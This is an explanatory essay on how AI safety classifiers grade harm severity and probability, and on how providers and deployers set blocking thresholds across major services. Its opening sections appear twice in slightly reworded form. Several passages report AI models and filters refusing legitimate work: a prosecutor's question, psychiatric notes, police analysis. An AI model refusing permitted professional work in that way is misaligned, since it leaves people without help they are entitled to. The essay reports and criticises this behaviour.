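# Harm severity scores in AI safety classifiers, and who sets the blocking threshold

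## What a severity score is and where the threshold comes in

A harm severity score is a grade that an automated system gives a piece of text or an image for how harmful it is. Companies that sell access to AI models or sell content moderation as a service grade both what people type into a product and what the AI model writes back. The usual grades are safe, low, medium and high. The grade doesn't block anything until someone sets a threshold, such as blocking all content graded medium or above. Many services leave much of that decision to the businesses that use them.

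A safety classifier is a model that assesses whether a prompt or response is harmful. One built on a language model is called a guard model. The provider is the company that builds the classifier and supplies its scores, such as Google, Microsoft, IBM or Amazon. The deployer is the business or institution that puts the classifier into its own product and acts on the scores, such as a game studio, a bank with a chatbot, or a school. The user, who wrote the message, usually deals only with the deployer and never sees a score.

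### One message from start to finish

Suppose a user of a company's writing assistant for office workers types, "My manager is an idiot. Write him a resignation letter that says so." The company's software has the classifier check the message, and the classifier gives it a separate score for each harm category on a fixed list. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists four main categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. This message might score "low" for harassment and "safe" for everything else.

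The software then compares each score with a threshold, or cutoff, which is the lowest score or level at which the product blocks or flags content. Suppose the company has set its harassment threshold at medium. The request scored low, which is below the threshold, so it goes to the language model, which writes the letter.

The letter now goes through its own check, since a fairly harmless request can produce a nasty answer. If the letter scores medium, the user sees a stock notice in its place, because a score equal to the threshold counts as reaching it (Google blocks content that "meets or exceeds" the threshold). IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes a similar arrangement, in which a prompt that fails the check never reaches the model and a short notice replaces any part of the output that fails. When the AI also operates other software on the user's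 behalf, Microsoft lists four places to check: the user's input, the instruction the AI is about to send to a tool, whatever the tool sends back, and the final output.

A deployer can use a score for more than blocking. Some services can return the label without blocking the text, so that the deployer's own software can log the text or send it to a person. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, which describes a scoring service for online comments, suggests giving feedback to commenters, helping moderators review comments, and letting readers filter what they see. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on its content safety service recommends that people review the machine's decisions, partly so that someone can help a user whose harmless post was flagged. A deployer can also set several thresholds for one category, such as logging text at low severity, sending it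 to a person at medium, and blocking it at high. The disagreement over who should set thresholds is mostly about the blocking threshold.

### Severity levels are ranks

A severity level is a step on a ranked scale of how harmful content is. The provider writes a rubric that defines what belongs at each level. In the short version of Microsoft's rubric, low covers mild material such as prejudiced views or mild depictions in fiction, medium covers bullying and graphic depictions, and high covers extremist content and the endorsement of serious harm.

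Such a scale is ordinal, meaning its steps have an order but no fixed distance between them. The term comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose 1946 paper *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* gave the hardness of minerals as the classic example. Minerals can be ranked from softest to hardest, but the ranking doesn't show how much harder one is than another. Stevens's test for an ordinal scale was that you can replace its numbers with any others that keep the same order without changing anything the scale legitimately measures.

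Providers often number the severity levels. Microsoft's content safety service returns 0, 2, 4 or 6, but nobody has shown that the steps between levels of harm are equal, so a 6 is not necessarily three times as bad as a 2. If the scores were 0, 1, 5 and 20 instead, a rule such as "block at medium and above" would block the same messages. Thresholds are therefore safe to use on an ordinal scale, because they depend only on the order of the scores. Averages also depend on the size of the steps. Suppose two chat rooms have ten messages each. In one, nine messages score 0 and one scores 6; in the other, seven score 0 and three score 2. Both average 0.6, so a dashboard of averages would show them as equally bad. With the substitute numbers, the first room averages 2 and the second 0.3. Stevens accepted that averaging ranks often gives useful results, but he warned that the averages are wrong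 to the extent that the steps are unequal.

Some services return severity as a decimal between 0 and 1, which the provider divides into levels before the deployer chooses a threshold. In the sample outputs in Google's *Safety and content filters*, a severity score of 0.28 is low and 0.31 is medium. A deployer that sets its threshold at "medium" therefore accepts Google's boundary between the two levels.

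### Probability is a different quantity

Many classifiers score harm probability, either instead of severity or alongside it. Harm probability is the classifier's estimate of how likely the content is to belong to a harm category, regardless of how bad the harm would be. If the classifier is well calibrated, about eight in ten items that score 0.8 will turn out to be harmful. Google defines severity as the degree of potential harm "should the content be harmful". The two scores measure different things, so the same content can score high on one and low on the other.

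Two invented messages from a game's chat show how probability and severity can differ. The first, "You absolute muppet," is clearly an insult, so its probability of harassment might be 0.97, but its severity is low. The second, "I know which bus you take. See you there tonight," could come from a friend making plans or from a stalker. A classifier with no other context might give it a probability of 0.3 and, if it is a threat, a high severity. A deployer that blocks at a probability of 0.5 would delete the insult and deliver the possible threat, while one that blocks at medium severity would do the reverse.

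Google's *Safety settings* compares two sentences. "The robot punched me" may well have the higher probability of being unsafe, though a reader might find "The robot slashed me up" more severe. The service covered by that guide blocks on probability alone. Google's platform for business customers can use both scores, and the two scores differ in a sample of its output, where a blocked response has 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content (high) and 0.43 for severity (medium).

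Severity levels are ranks, so multiplying severity by the probability of harm gives a result that depends on the numbers arbitrarily assigned to the levels. Changing those numbers can reverse the order of two messages. If severity were measured in real units, the standard approach would be for a deployer to calculate expected harm this way and block on it.

The evidence suggests that a classifier's probability doesn't track severity closely enough to stand in for it. For *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) had experts grade the severity of 988 language model responses, then measured how confidently several guard models labelled the harmful ones "unsafe". For two of them, LlamaGuard3 and MD-Judge, average confidence did not rise steadily with severity. LlamaGuard3 and the team's own model both averaged above 0.9 at every level of harm, which leaves little room to tell a mild case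 from a grave one. Yin and colleagues also tested whether confidence ranked responses to the same prompt in order of severity. Of the 279 prompts with more than one response, the ranking was wrong on 56 (20%) for LlamaGuard3, 70 (25%) for MD-Judge and 80 (29%) for their own model. They attribute this to training that rewarded only the right word, "safe" or "unsafe", so nothing pushed the probability to reflect how bad the content was. That mechanism seems right to me, and it would apply to any classifier trained on yes-or-no labels.

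## What a severity score is and where the threshold comes in

A harm severity score is a grade that an automated system gives to text or an image to show how harmful it is. Companies that sell access to AI models or content moderation services grade both what people type into a product and what the AI model writes back. The usual grades are safe, low, medium and high. A grade doesn't block content until somebody sets a threshold, such as medium and above, and many services leave much of that decision to the business using them.

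A safety classifier is a model that assesses whether a prompt or response is harmful. One built on a language model is called a guard model. The provider is the company that builds the classifier and supplies its scores, such as Google, Microsoft, IBM or Amazon. The deployer is the business or institution that puts the classifier into its own product and acts on the scores, such as a game studio, a bank with a chatbot, or a school. The user, who wrote the message, usually deals only with the deployer and never sees a score.

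### One message from start to finish

Suppose a company runs a writing assistant for office workers, and a user types, "My manager is an idiot. Write him a resignation letter that says so." The company's software runs the message through a classifier, which gives it a separate score for each harm category on a fixed list. The four main categories in Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* are harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. This message might be scored "low" for harassment and "safe" for everything else.

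The software then compares each score with a threshold, also called a cutoff. The product blocks or flags content whose score or level is at or above the threshold. If the company has set its threshold for harassment at medium, the request in this example is below it because it scored low, so the language model receives the request and writes the letter.

The letter now gets its own check, since a fairly harmless request can produce a nasty answer. If the letter scores medium, the user sees a stock notice instead, because a score equal to the threshold counts as reaching it. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes a similar arrangement, in which a prompt that fails the check never reaches the model and a short notice replaces any part of the output that fails. Microsoft lists four points to check when the AI also operates other software for the user: the user's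 input, the instruction the AI is about to send to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output.

Blocking is only one thing a deployer can do with a score. Some services will return the label and leave the text alone, so that the deployer's own software can log it or pass it to a person. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, which describes a service that scores online comments, suggests giving feedback to the commenter, helping moderators review comments, or letting readers filter what they see. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on its content safety service recommends that people review the system's decisions, partly so that someone can help a user whose harmless post was flagged. A deployer can also tie several actions to one scale, logging text at low severity, sending it to a human at medium and blocking it at high. It then has three thresholds for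 that category. The debate over who should set thresholds is mostly about the one for blocking.

### Severity levels are ranks

A severity level is a step on a ranked scale of how bad content is. The provider writes a rubric that defines each level. In the short version of Microsoft's rubric, low covers mild material such as prejudiced views or depictions in fiction, medium covers bullying and graphic depictions, and high covers extremist content and the endorsement of serious harm.

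Such a scale is ordinal, meaning its steps have an order but no fixed distance between them. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the hardness of minerals as the classic example. The scale ranks one mineral above another but does not measure how much harder it is. His test for an ordinal scale was whether it still works when you replace its numbers with any others that keep the same order.

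This matters because providers often label the steps with numbers. Microsoft's content safety service returns 0, 2, 4 or 6, where a 6 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily three times as bad. If the scores were 0, 1, 5 and 20 instead, a rule such as "block at medium and above" would block exactly the same messages, so thresholds are safe to use on an ordinal scale. Averages are unsafe because they depend on which numbers are chosen. Suppose two chat rooms have ten messages each. In one room, nine messages score 0 and one scores 6; in the other, seven score 0 and three score 2. Both average 0.6, and a dashboard would show them as equally bad. Under the substitute numbers, the first room averages 2 and the second 0.3. Stevens tolerated averaging ranks because it often leads to useful results, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal.

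Some services return a severity score between 0 and 1 and then divide that range into levels. The provider sets the boundaries between levels before the deployer chooses a threshold. In the sample outputs in Google's *Safety and content filters*, a score of 0.28 is labeled low and a score of 0.31 medium. A deployer that picks "medium" as its threshold therefore accepts Google's boundary between the two.

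### Probability is a different quantity

Many classifiers score harm probability, either instead of severity or alongside it. Harm probability is the classifier's estimate of how likely the content is to belong to a harm category, regardless of how bad the harm would be. (A score of 0.8 means that eight in ten such items are harmful only if the classifier is well calibrated.) Google defines severity as the degree of potential harm "should the content be harmful". The same content can score high on one measure and low on the other.

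A message can score high on probability and low on severity, or the reverse, as two invented messages from a game's chat show. The first reads "You absolute muppet." It is almost certainly an insult, so the probability of harassment might be 0.97, but the severity is low. The second reads "I know which bus you take. See you there tonight." It could come from a friend making plans or from a stalker. A classifier with no other context might put the probability of harassment at 0.3 and rate the severity, if it is a threat, as high. A deployer that blocks messages at a probability of 0.5 or above would delete the insult and deliver the possible threat. A deployer that blocks at medium severity or above would do the reverse.

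Google's *Safety settings* gives an example in which "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader might find the second sentence more severe. The service that guide covers blocks on probability alone. Google's platform for business customers can use both probability and severity scores.

Blocking on expected harm, which is probability times severity, is the standard approach when severity is measured in real units. Severity levels are only ranks, so the result depends on whichever numbers someone chose for them. On Microsoft's scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, the muppet scores slightly worse than the bus (1.94 against 1.8). If the levels were numbered 0, 1, 5, 20, the bus would score about six times worse than the muppet.

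The evidence suggests that a classifier's probability is not a reliable substitute for a severity score. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 988 responses with severity labels from human experts, and measured how confidently three guard models called the harmful ones "unsafe". For two of them, LlamaGuard3 and MD-Judge, average confidence did not rise steadily with severity. LlamaGuard3 and the team's own model both averaged above 0.9 at every level of harm, which leaves little room to tell mild cases from grave ones. Among the 279 prompts with more than one response, confidence failed to rank the responses in order of severity on 56 prompts for LlamaGuard3, 70 for MD-Judge and 80 for the team's own model. Yin and colleagues suspect this is because training rewarded only the correct word, "safe" or "unsafe", and so never pushed the probability to reflect severity.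 If so, the same problem should occur in any classifier trained on yes-or-no labels.

### Why a lower threshold is stricter

The lower the threshold, the stricter the product, meaning the more it blocks. A product with its threshold set at low blocks everything rated low or above, while one set at high blocks only the most severe content. This also applies to finer scales. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores risk from 0 to 100 and sets the cutoff at 20 for a strict product, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one. On IBM's 0-to-1 likelihood scale, a threshold of 0.1 or 0.2 catches more harmful text but also more harmless text, and a threshold of 1 turns the filter off.

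People, including providers, often confuse which thresholds are stricter. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* correctly calls the setting that blocks low, medium and high severity content the "strictest". But Microsoft's overview of the same controls labels the Low threshold "least restrictive" and the High threshold "most restrictive", although the descriptions beside those labels imply the opposite. A children's publisher that relied on the labels would choose High and get the loosest filter available, short of having none. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, adds to the confusion with a "filter strength" setting, where a higher setting does block more.

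### The two errors

No classifier sorts every message correctly, so any threshold will block some acceptable content (false positives) and let through some content that the deployer should have blocked (false negatives).

Suppose a careful person applying the deployer's rules would block 100 of 1,000 messages. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Harmful messages blocked | Misses | Wrongful blocks | Acceptable messages let through |
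|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (strictest) | 95 | 5 | 120 | 780 |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 30 | 870 |
| High (loosest) | 50 | 50 | 5 | 895 |

Moving the threshold from high to medium catches 30 more harmful messages but wrongly blocks 25 more harmless ones, a trade many deployers would accept. Moving it from medium to low catches another 15 and wrongly blocks another 90, or six wrongful blocks for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful block, which can't be determined from the classifier. Microsoft's first suggestion for deployers who run into either error is to try a different severity threshold. This can reduce one error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a better classifier.

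The share of blocked messages that are harmless also depends on how common harmful messages are. Suppose only 10 in 1,000 messages are harmful and the classifier is as accurate as before. With the threshold at medium, it blocks 8 harmful messages and 33 harmless ones, so about four out of five blocked messages are harmless.

Deployers have different rules about what to allow. Ding and colleagues point out that the social network X permits consensual adult sexual content with a proper label, while some Reddit communities require posts fit for a general audience. Letting the same post through would therefore be a miss only in those Reddit communities. A deployer might raise its threshold because its rules allow more, or because it has the same rules as other deployers but wants fewer wrongful blocks. The threshold setting alone doesn't show which reason the deployer had.

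### Defaults, floors and the dispute

The default is the threshold that applies if the deployer changes nothing. Microsoft's filters default to medium, while the adjustable filters on Google's recent models are off by default. The floor is the minimum blocking that the deployer cannot switch off. For example, Google always blocks content that endangers children. The deployer can choose any setting between the floor and the strictest one offered.

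People disagree about how much freedom deployers should have to move the threshold. A single threshold for everyone ignores differences between uses, such as a children's game and a crime novelist's writing tool. But if deployers can move it, nobody may be accountable for where it is set, because the provider can blame the deployer's setting and the deployer can blame the provider's scores.

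## Who sets the threshold on the main services today

On all the large services, the deployer picks the blocking threshold. The provider decides what the scores measure, what happens if the deployer doesn't pick a threshold, and which filters the deployer can't switch off. Providers have made very different choices, and some have documented them badly.

Microsoft applies its filters automatically to the AI models on its Foundry platform, and sells the classifier behind those filters separately as Azure AI Content Safety. Google offers its Gemini models to developers through the Gemini API and to business customers through its cloud platform. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running models from many companies, has an optional set of filters called Guardrails. OpenAI runs a free moderation endpoint that takes text or an image and returns scores. A deployer can also download an open-weight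 guard model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public, and run it on its own computers. Examples include Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Service | What it scores | Scale | Default | Deployer can change | Fixed, or needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Severity | Safe, low, medium, high | Blocks from medium (from low for catalogue image models) | Threshold per category | Approval to switch off the main filters, with exceptions |
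| Azure AI Content Safety | Severity | 0 to 7, or 0, 2, 4, 6 | Returns scores only | Threshold and action | No floor on the deployer's threshold |
| Gemini API | Probability | Negligible, low, medium, high | Off | Threshold per category | Child safety and other core protections fixed |
| Google's cloud platform | Probability and severity | The same four levels, plus scores from 0 to 1 | Off | Threshold and blocking method | Filters for child abuse material and personal data fixed |
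| Amazon Guardrails filters | Confidence | None, low, medium, high | None; deployer must choose | Strength and action | Amazon's own abuse checks fixed |
| Amazon's detect-only checks | "Severity" (strength of match) | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 | Returns scores only | Threshold and action | Amazon's own abuse checks fixed |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Confidence | 0 to 1, plus a yes-or-no flag | Returns scores only | Threshold and action | Approval to use a separate child abuse image classifier |
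| Qwen3Guard | A label | Safe, controversial, unsafe | Deployer chooses | Strict or loose mode | Nothing |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Fit with the deployer's policy | Whatever the policy defines | Deployer writes the policy | The policy itself | Nothing |

### What the services score

Microsoft grades severity, and its full scale for text runs from 0 to 7. It intends the number to reflect how serious the consequences of showing the content would be. Deployers can ask for a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges neighbouring levels in pairs, so both 4 and 5 become 4 (Microsoft, *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety*). A deployer that wants to allow a 4 and block a 5 therefore needs the full scale. Foundry uses the four named levels, and its standard report on a message gives the category, the level and whether the filter blocked it, but not the classifier's confidence.

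The levels in AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* indicate how confident the classifier is that a statement belongs to a category such as hate or insults, not how severe the harm is. A mild but obvious insult would presumably score high for insults, even if it does little harm.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced a second way to run these checks, meant for AI agents that may take dozens of steps on a single request. It returns a number, which AWS calls a severity score, for the deployer's own software to act on. The score has six possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 has the same effect as one of 0.6.

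AWS's *Score definitions* describes this score as a property of the content, not the model's certainty. But it defines the score as how strongly the content matches the category, which isn't quite the same as how bad the content is. The muppet message is a very clear insult, so it could score close to 1 under this definition. A deployer that expects "severity" to mean what it means at Microsoft may set the wrong threshold.

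For each category, OpenAI returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1, which it defines as the model's confidence. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, the company calibrated these scores to reflect the likelihood that content belongs to the category. Only the list of categories reflects severity, with separate entries for violence and graphic violence, and for harassment and threatening harassment. In the sample in OpenAI's *Moderation*, the model flags a frame from a war film for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. A film archive could ignore the violence score and block only on graphic violence.

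This endpoint checks images for only some categories and returns 0 for the others, so a harassment score of 0 on an image means that the model did not check it for harassment.

Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe and loose mode treats it as safe, which amounts to a threshold with two settings. gpt-oss-safeguard has no fixed scale. The deployer sends a policy along with the content, and the model judges the content against it, so the deployer writes the rubric as well as choosing the threshold.

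### A blocked response under Google's two methods

Google's cloud platform scores both probability and severity, so a deployer chooses a blocking method as well as a threshold. The PROBABILITY method uses only the probability score, while the SEVERITY method, the default for API requests, uses both scores.

Google gives a sample response that its filter blocked for dangerous content. The probability score is 0.954, which Google rates high, and the severity score is 0.434, which it rates medium. If the deployer set the threshold at low or medium, the filter would block this response using either score, because both are rated at least medium.

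The methods could disagree only at the loosest active setting, "block only high". PROBABILITY would still block the response, since its probability is high. SEVERITY might or might not block it, depending on how Google combines the two scores, which its documentation leaves unclear. The documentation says the setting blocks content when the probability score "or" the severity score is high. Taken literally, this means the filter would block the response because one high score is enough. But "or" might mean whichever score the chosen method relies on, in which case SEVERITY would allow the response because its severity is medium.

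Google's other examples don't settle the matter. In one about jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the code sets the threshold to "block only high", but the sample result below it shows a prompt blocked at medium severity. Perhaps Google took the result from a test with a different setting.

The choice of method matters more for a message like "I know which bus you take" if the classifier gives it a low probability and a high severity. With the threshold at medium, PROBABILITY allows the message, while SEVERITY blocks it on either reading of "or". Google's web console offers only the PROBABILITY method. If a deployer tests its thresholds there and then copies them into its software without naming a method, the software will use SEVERITY and could block different messages.

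Google's severity levels don't start at the same score in every harm category. In its samples, a severity score of 0.22 counts as medium for harassment, while 0.28 counts as low for hate speech.

### If the deployer changes nothing

Suppose a company builds the same chatbot on each service and leaves every setting alone.

Microsoft Foundry's default filters block hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm from medium severity, in both prompts and responses. Microsoft uses this default for the OpenAI models it hosts, including image generators and nearly all audio models. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, text models in its wider catalogue also block from medium, while image models block more strictly, from low.

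Google has left Gemini's adjustable filters off by default since Gemini 2.5, citing "the model's inherent safety". It advises deployers to change the setting only if their application consistently needs it. That may be good advice for most products, but Google gives no figures in its guide to support it.

On the cloud platform, a filter that is off returns no scores, so a deployer that keeps this default collects none of the data that would help it decide whether it needs a threshold.

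Google's documentation is also inconsistent about the default. The cloud documentation lists "off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but further down the same page, the instructions for sending a request to Gemini 2.5 Flash label "block medium and above" as the default. As of October 2026, the Gemini API guide lists only "off" as the default, so the other label is probably left over from older models.

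Amazon's filters don't run until the company using the service creates a guardrail. For each filter it includes, the company must set a strength for prompts and a strength for responses, according to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, though it can choose "none" for either.

OpenAI's endpoint never blocks anything. When a deployer requests moderation scores along with a response, the model generates the response as usual, and OpenAI tells deployers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. A company that ignores the scores therefore has no filter. The scores arrive only after the full response is ready, so a deployer whose product shows text as the model writes it has to either hold the text back or accept that users may read some of it before the check finishes.

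### How far a deployer can loosen the filters

Microsoft lets any customer set the threshold at low, medium or high severity, and even the loosest of these settings blocks high-severity content. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off or have it label content without blocking. In December 2025, Microsoft accepted applications only from "managed customers" and said it was not possible to become one at that time. As of June 2026, it still let only approved customers turn filters off, so a new customer would probably have to keep blocking high-severity content.

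That floor doesn't always apply. In the older version of Foundry, a deployer using a model from the catalogue can switch filtering off on the deployment page, and Microsoft doesn't mention any need for approval. If the deployer connects to the model through an interface other than Microsoft's standard one, the filters don't run unless the deployer adds them. The limits on a customer therefore depend on which model they use and how they connect to it.

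Microsoft set a firmer floor for its Windows AI APIs, which let apps use AI features built into Windows. In mid-2025 Microsoft made the loosest setting unavailable there, so developers could keep the medium default or go stricter. (Its own code sample sets one category to high anyway.)

Google sets its minimum protections by subject matter. It keeps protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons running on every Gemini model. Its filters for child sexual abuse material and for sensitive personal data, such as national ID numbers, apply to every request. Deployers can't change these protections, but they can switch off the filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content without Google's approval.

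A deployer can go without a hate speech filter on Gemini but needs approval to do so on Foundry. The reverse is true for personal data, since Microsoft's filter for it is optional and was off by default in late 2025.

Google's "block none" setting stops the blocking but still returns the scores, which makes it useful to a deployer that wants to do its own moderation. On the cloud platform, Google doesn't offer this setting to all users for its fully released models. A customer may therefore need permission to get scores without blocking, even though they don't need permission to turn the filter off.

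On Bedrock a deployer can set every filter to none, but it can't control the checks that AWS runs for its own purposes. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes an automated scan for child sexual abuse images, after which AWS may block the request and report it to the authorities. AWS also stores all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, except for some customers with a temporary exemption. Its staff may review traffic flagged by a classifier whose threshold the deployer doesn't set.

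A model can also refuse a request because of its own training, and changing the guardrail's threshold will not prevent that. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* gives the example of police analysts who need to review threatening messages. It advises checking whether the model's developer permits the use, since some restrictions are absolute and others allow exceptions, and then testing several models on realistic data.

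OpenAI's endpoint has no floor because it doesn't block. Deployers do need OpenAI's approval to use a separate classifier that checks images for child sexual abuse material, whereas Microsoft requires approval to remove a filter. Neither restriction applies to the open-weight models. Anyone running Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard can change any setting or retrain the model.

The deployer may also be several teams that choose different settings, so the threshold a company's lawyers approved may not be the one in force. On Foundry, one team can set a threshold on a model while another builds an agent on it, and the agent's settings completely replace the model's. Microsoft also lets a developer name a different configuration in a single request, which overrides the one attached to the model.

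### Labels that point in opposite directions

Setting the control to "high" blocks the least content at Microsoft and the most at Amazon. Amazon's setting is a filter strength, and the strongest filter blocks content even when the classifier has low confidence that the content is harmful. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* includes a sample record with "low" confidence and "high" filter strength, and the guardrail would block that text if blocking were turned on.

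A higher setting makes Amazon's older filters stricter but its newer checks looser. AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* advises deployers who want a highly restricted product to set the threshold at the lower end. A customer who moved from the filters to the newer checks and translated "high" strength into a threshold of 0.8 would go from the strictest setting to nearly the loosest.

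The reversed labels in Microsoft's overview of its controls, which call the low threshold "least restrictive", also appeared in its guide to harm categories as of June 2026. The descriptions beside the labels are almost certainly correct, because they match Microsoft's account of its medium default, which blocks medium- and high-severity content and allows low-severity content.

Microsoft's practical advice contains the same confusion. It recommends that deployers "start restrictive, then relax" by beginning with higher severity thresholds and adjusting downward, but deployers who do this will start with the loosest filter and tighten it. When a filter blocks legitimate content, Microsoft suggests that the level may be too restrictive and gives "High blocking" as the example. A deployer that responds by moving from high to medium will wrongly block more content.

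Google's console names its settings "block few", "block some" and "block most", so nobody has to work out whether a higher setting blocks more or less. Other providers could easily do the same.

### When the provider changes the classifier

A deployer usually chooses a threshold by looking at how the current classifier scores its content. Suppose it blocks messages that score 0.7 or higher, and the provider then releases a new version that scores some borderline messages at 0.65 instead of 0.72. Those messages now get through, although the deployer has changed nothing.

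OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint, and it warns deployers that policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". A deployer can use OpenAI's yes-or-no flag instead, but then OpenAI sets the threshold. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists a version of the model dated September 2024 alongside the one named "latest". Requesting the dated version should keep the scores steady for as long as OpenAI supports it.

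Google makes the clearest promise, which is that it won't update the adjustable filters on a model it has already released, though later models may have different ones. The deployer therefore knows to retest its threshold whenever it changes models. It will eventually have to change models because Google retires old ones, and by October 2026 Google had deprecated most of the Gemini 2.5 family.

Amazon changed its filters at least twice in 2025. In June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) announced a Standard tier with better detection and support for more languages. In November, AWS improved how that tier handles coding, according to its *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. Better detection can change the confidence level assigned to the same text, so a deployer would be wise to retest after either kind of change.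 Amazon's detect mode is useful for this because it reports what the guardrail finds without blocking anything.

Microsoft advises deployers to repeat their measurements after they update a guardrail, but its setup guides don't include the same advice for when Microsoft updates the classifier. Deployers that run an open-weight model don't get unexpected updates, because their copy stays the same until they replace it. Until then, it also keeps any faults that the developer has since fixed.

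## The case for letting deployers choose

Many providers and researchers think it would be a mistake for a provider to apply one threshold to every customer, even though doing so would spare customers all these settings. Whether a message does harm depends on where it appears, and even two deployers who agree on which messages are harmful may face very different consequences from a miss or a wrongful block.

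### The same words in different products

Google explains why its filters are adjustable with the example of a developer writing video game dialogue, who "may deem it acceptable to allow more content" that the filter rates as dangerous. A threat to burn down a village is ordinary dialogue for a villain in a fantasy game, but it could be real if a stranger makes it in a chat room.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, object to what they call the "one-size-fits-all" model, whose provider decides once what is unsafe for everybody. They point out that managers who run harassment training need to recognise discriminatory language, so they have to be able to look at it. In one of their tests, a model had instructions to help a public prosecutor discuss how offenders choose their victims. The prosecutor's question was why the targets in a case were all male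 college students of colour. The model refused, on the grounds that its answer could help someone discriminate. (That refusal came from the model's own training, which no filter threshold would change, but a filter can make the same mistake.)

Context can also call for more blocking. Another test case was a book publisher in the Arab and Islamic regions that wanted no alcohol in its stories. A more permissive model was given the publisher's rules but still wrote about a man who opens a bar serving beer and wine. Few general-purpose rubrics would count a glass of wine in a story as harmful at any level.

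*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) calls the criteria for bad behaviour "heavily application-dependent". A medical service may want to filter sexual content without blocking discussions of anatomy, and a model that summarises news should be able to discuss the violence in an article without helping anyone plan an attack. The paper also cites Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake, an error that standard lists of harm categories don't cover.

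A professional moderator interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) found it hard to tell "friendly banter" from "true harm", because so much depends on whether the people are friends. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found that communities differ in their attitudes to reclaimed slurs, which the people they target have taken up for their own use. A provider's classifier usually receives little beyond the text, while the deployer at least knows whether it runs a group chat for friends or a public comment section. Standards also shift over time, as Ding and colleagues note, so a threshold that suits a product today may not suit it next year.

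### Legitimate work that filters block

The clearest complaint comes from a company that makes transcription software for doctors. In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Müller (2025) explained that the company was extending its product to psychologists and psychiatrists, and that the self-harm filter kept blocking their notes. A psychiatrist has to record whether or not a patient has had suicidal thoughts, and the filter blocked both kinds of note. Müller had already customised the filters and applied for an exemption. The only users were licensed clinicians, and the patients had consented.

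A moderator replying for Microsoft conceded most of this. The moderator wrote that the filters are deliberately conservative about self-harm and that the model cannot inherently tell a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. As a workaround, the moderator suggested that clinicians review each transcript and send the model only redacted or approved passages, which would bring back some of the work the software is supposed to save.

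This is one developer's account, and part of the problem is classifier error, since a note that a patient denies suicidal thoughts isn't harmful under any sensible rubric. But the error hurts a psychiatric clinic far more than it hurts most deployers. The filter also doesn't seem to protect anyone when the only reader is the clinician who dictated the note.

In *Regarding opting out of Azure OpenAI content filtering*, a developer posting as 9 Spl (2023) described using a model to analyse survey answers, some of which the filter blocked even though they seemed ordinary. The developer wanted to opt out because the company wrote the prompts itself, so the public could not use them to extract something harmful. A Microsoft employee replied with a link to the application form.

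Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis built an app to test whether hearing migrants' stories changes their neighbours' attitudes. DI2 Accelerator's *Empowering empathy with AI* describes how people with immigrant backgrounds record their stories and the university's private version of ChatGPT transcribes, translates and tags them. People describing abuse they received will often quote it, so a strict hate filter could easily interfere with this work and would be most likely to block stories told by the targets of abuse.

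According to *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024), automated moderation has a history of wrongly flagging text by and about marginalised groups, and AI companies now use such filters on what their models write. University of Chicago researchers reviewed more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in AI tools and found writers who couldn't include violence in historical or fantasy stories. One user had stopped using a tool for fear of "triggering arbitrary warnings". These posts can't show how often wrongful blocks happen, because annoyed users are more likely to post. The same users generally agreed that the filters catch obviously malicious material.

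Microsoft has accepted part of the argument in its own office software. An administrator can let a chosen group of staff switch off harmful content protection in Copilot Chat, one conversation at a time, for investigations, law enforcement, legal review or social work. Microsoft says the option is for "people whose work might demand it".

### What each error costs

A little algebra shows why deployers who agree completely on which messages count as harmful can still need different thresholds.

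Let p be the harm probability of a message. Let C_miss be the cost of letting a harmful message through and C_block the cost of blocking an acceptable one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. A deployer that allows the message can expect to lose p × C_miss. If it blocks the message, it can expect to lose (1 − p) × C_block. It should therefore block when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

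Adding p × C_block to both sides gives p × (C_miss + C_block) > C_block, so the best cutoff is

C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

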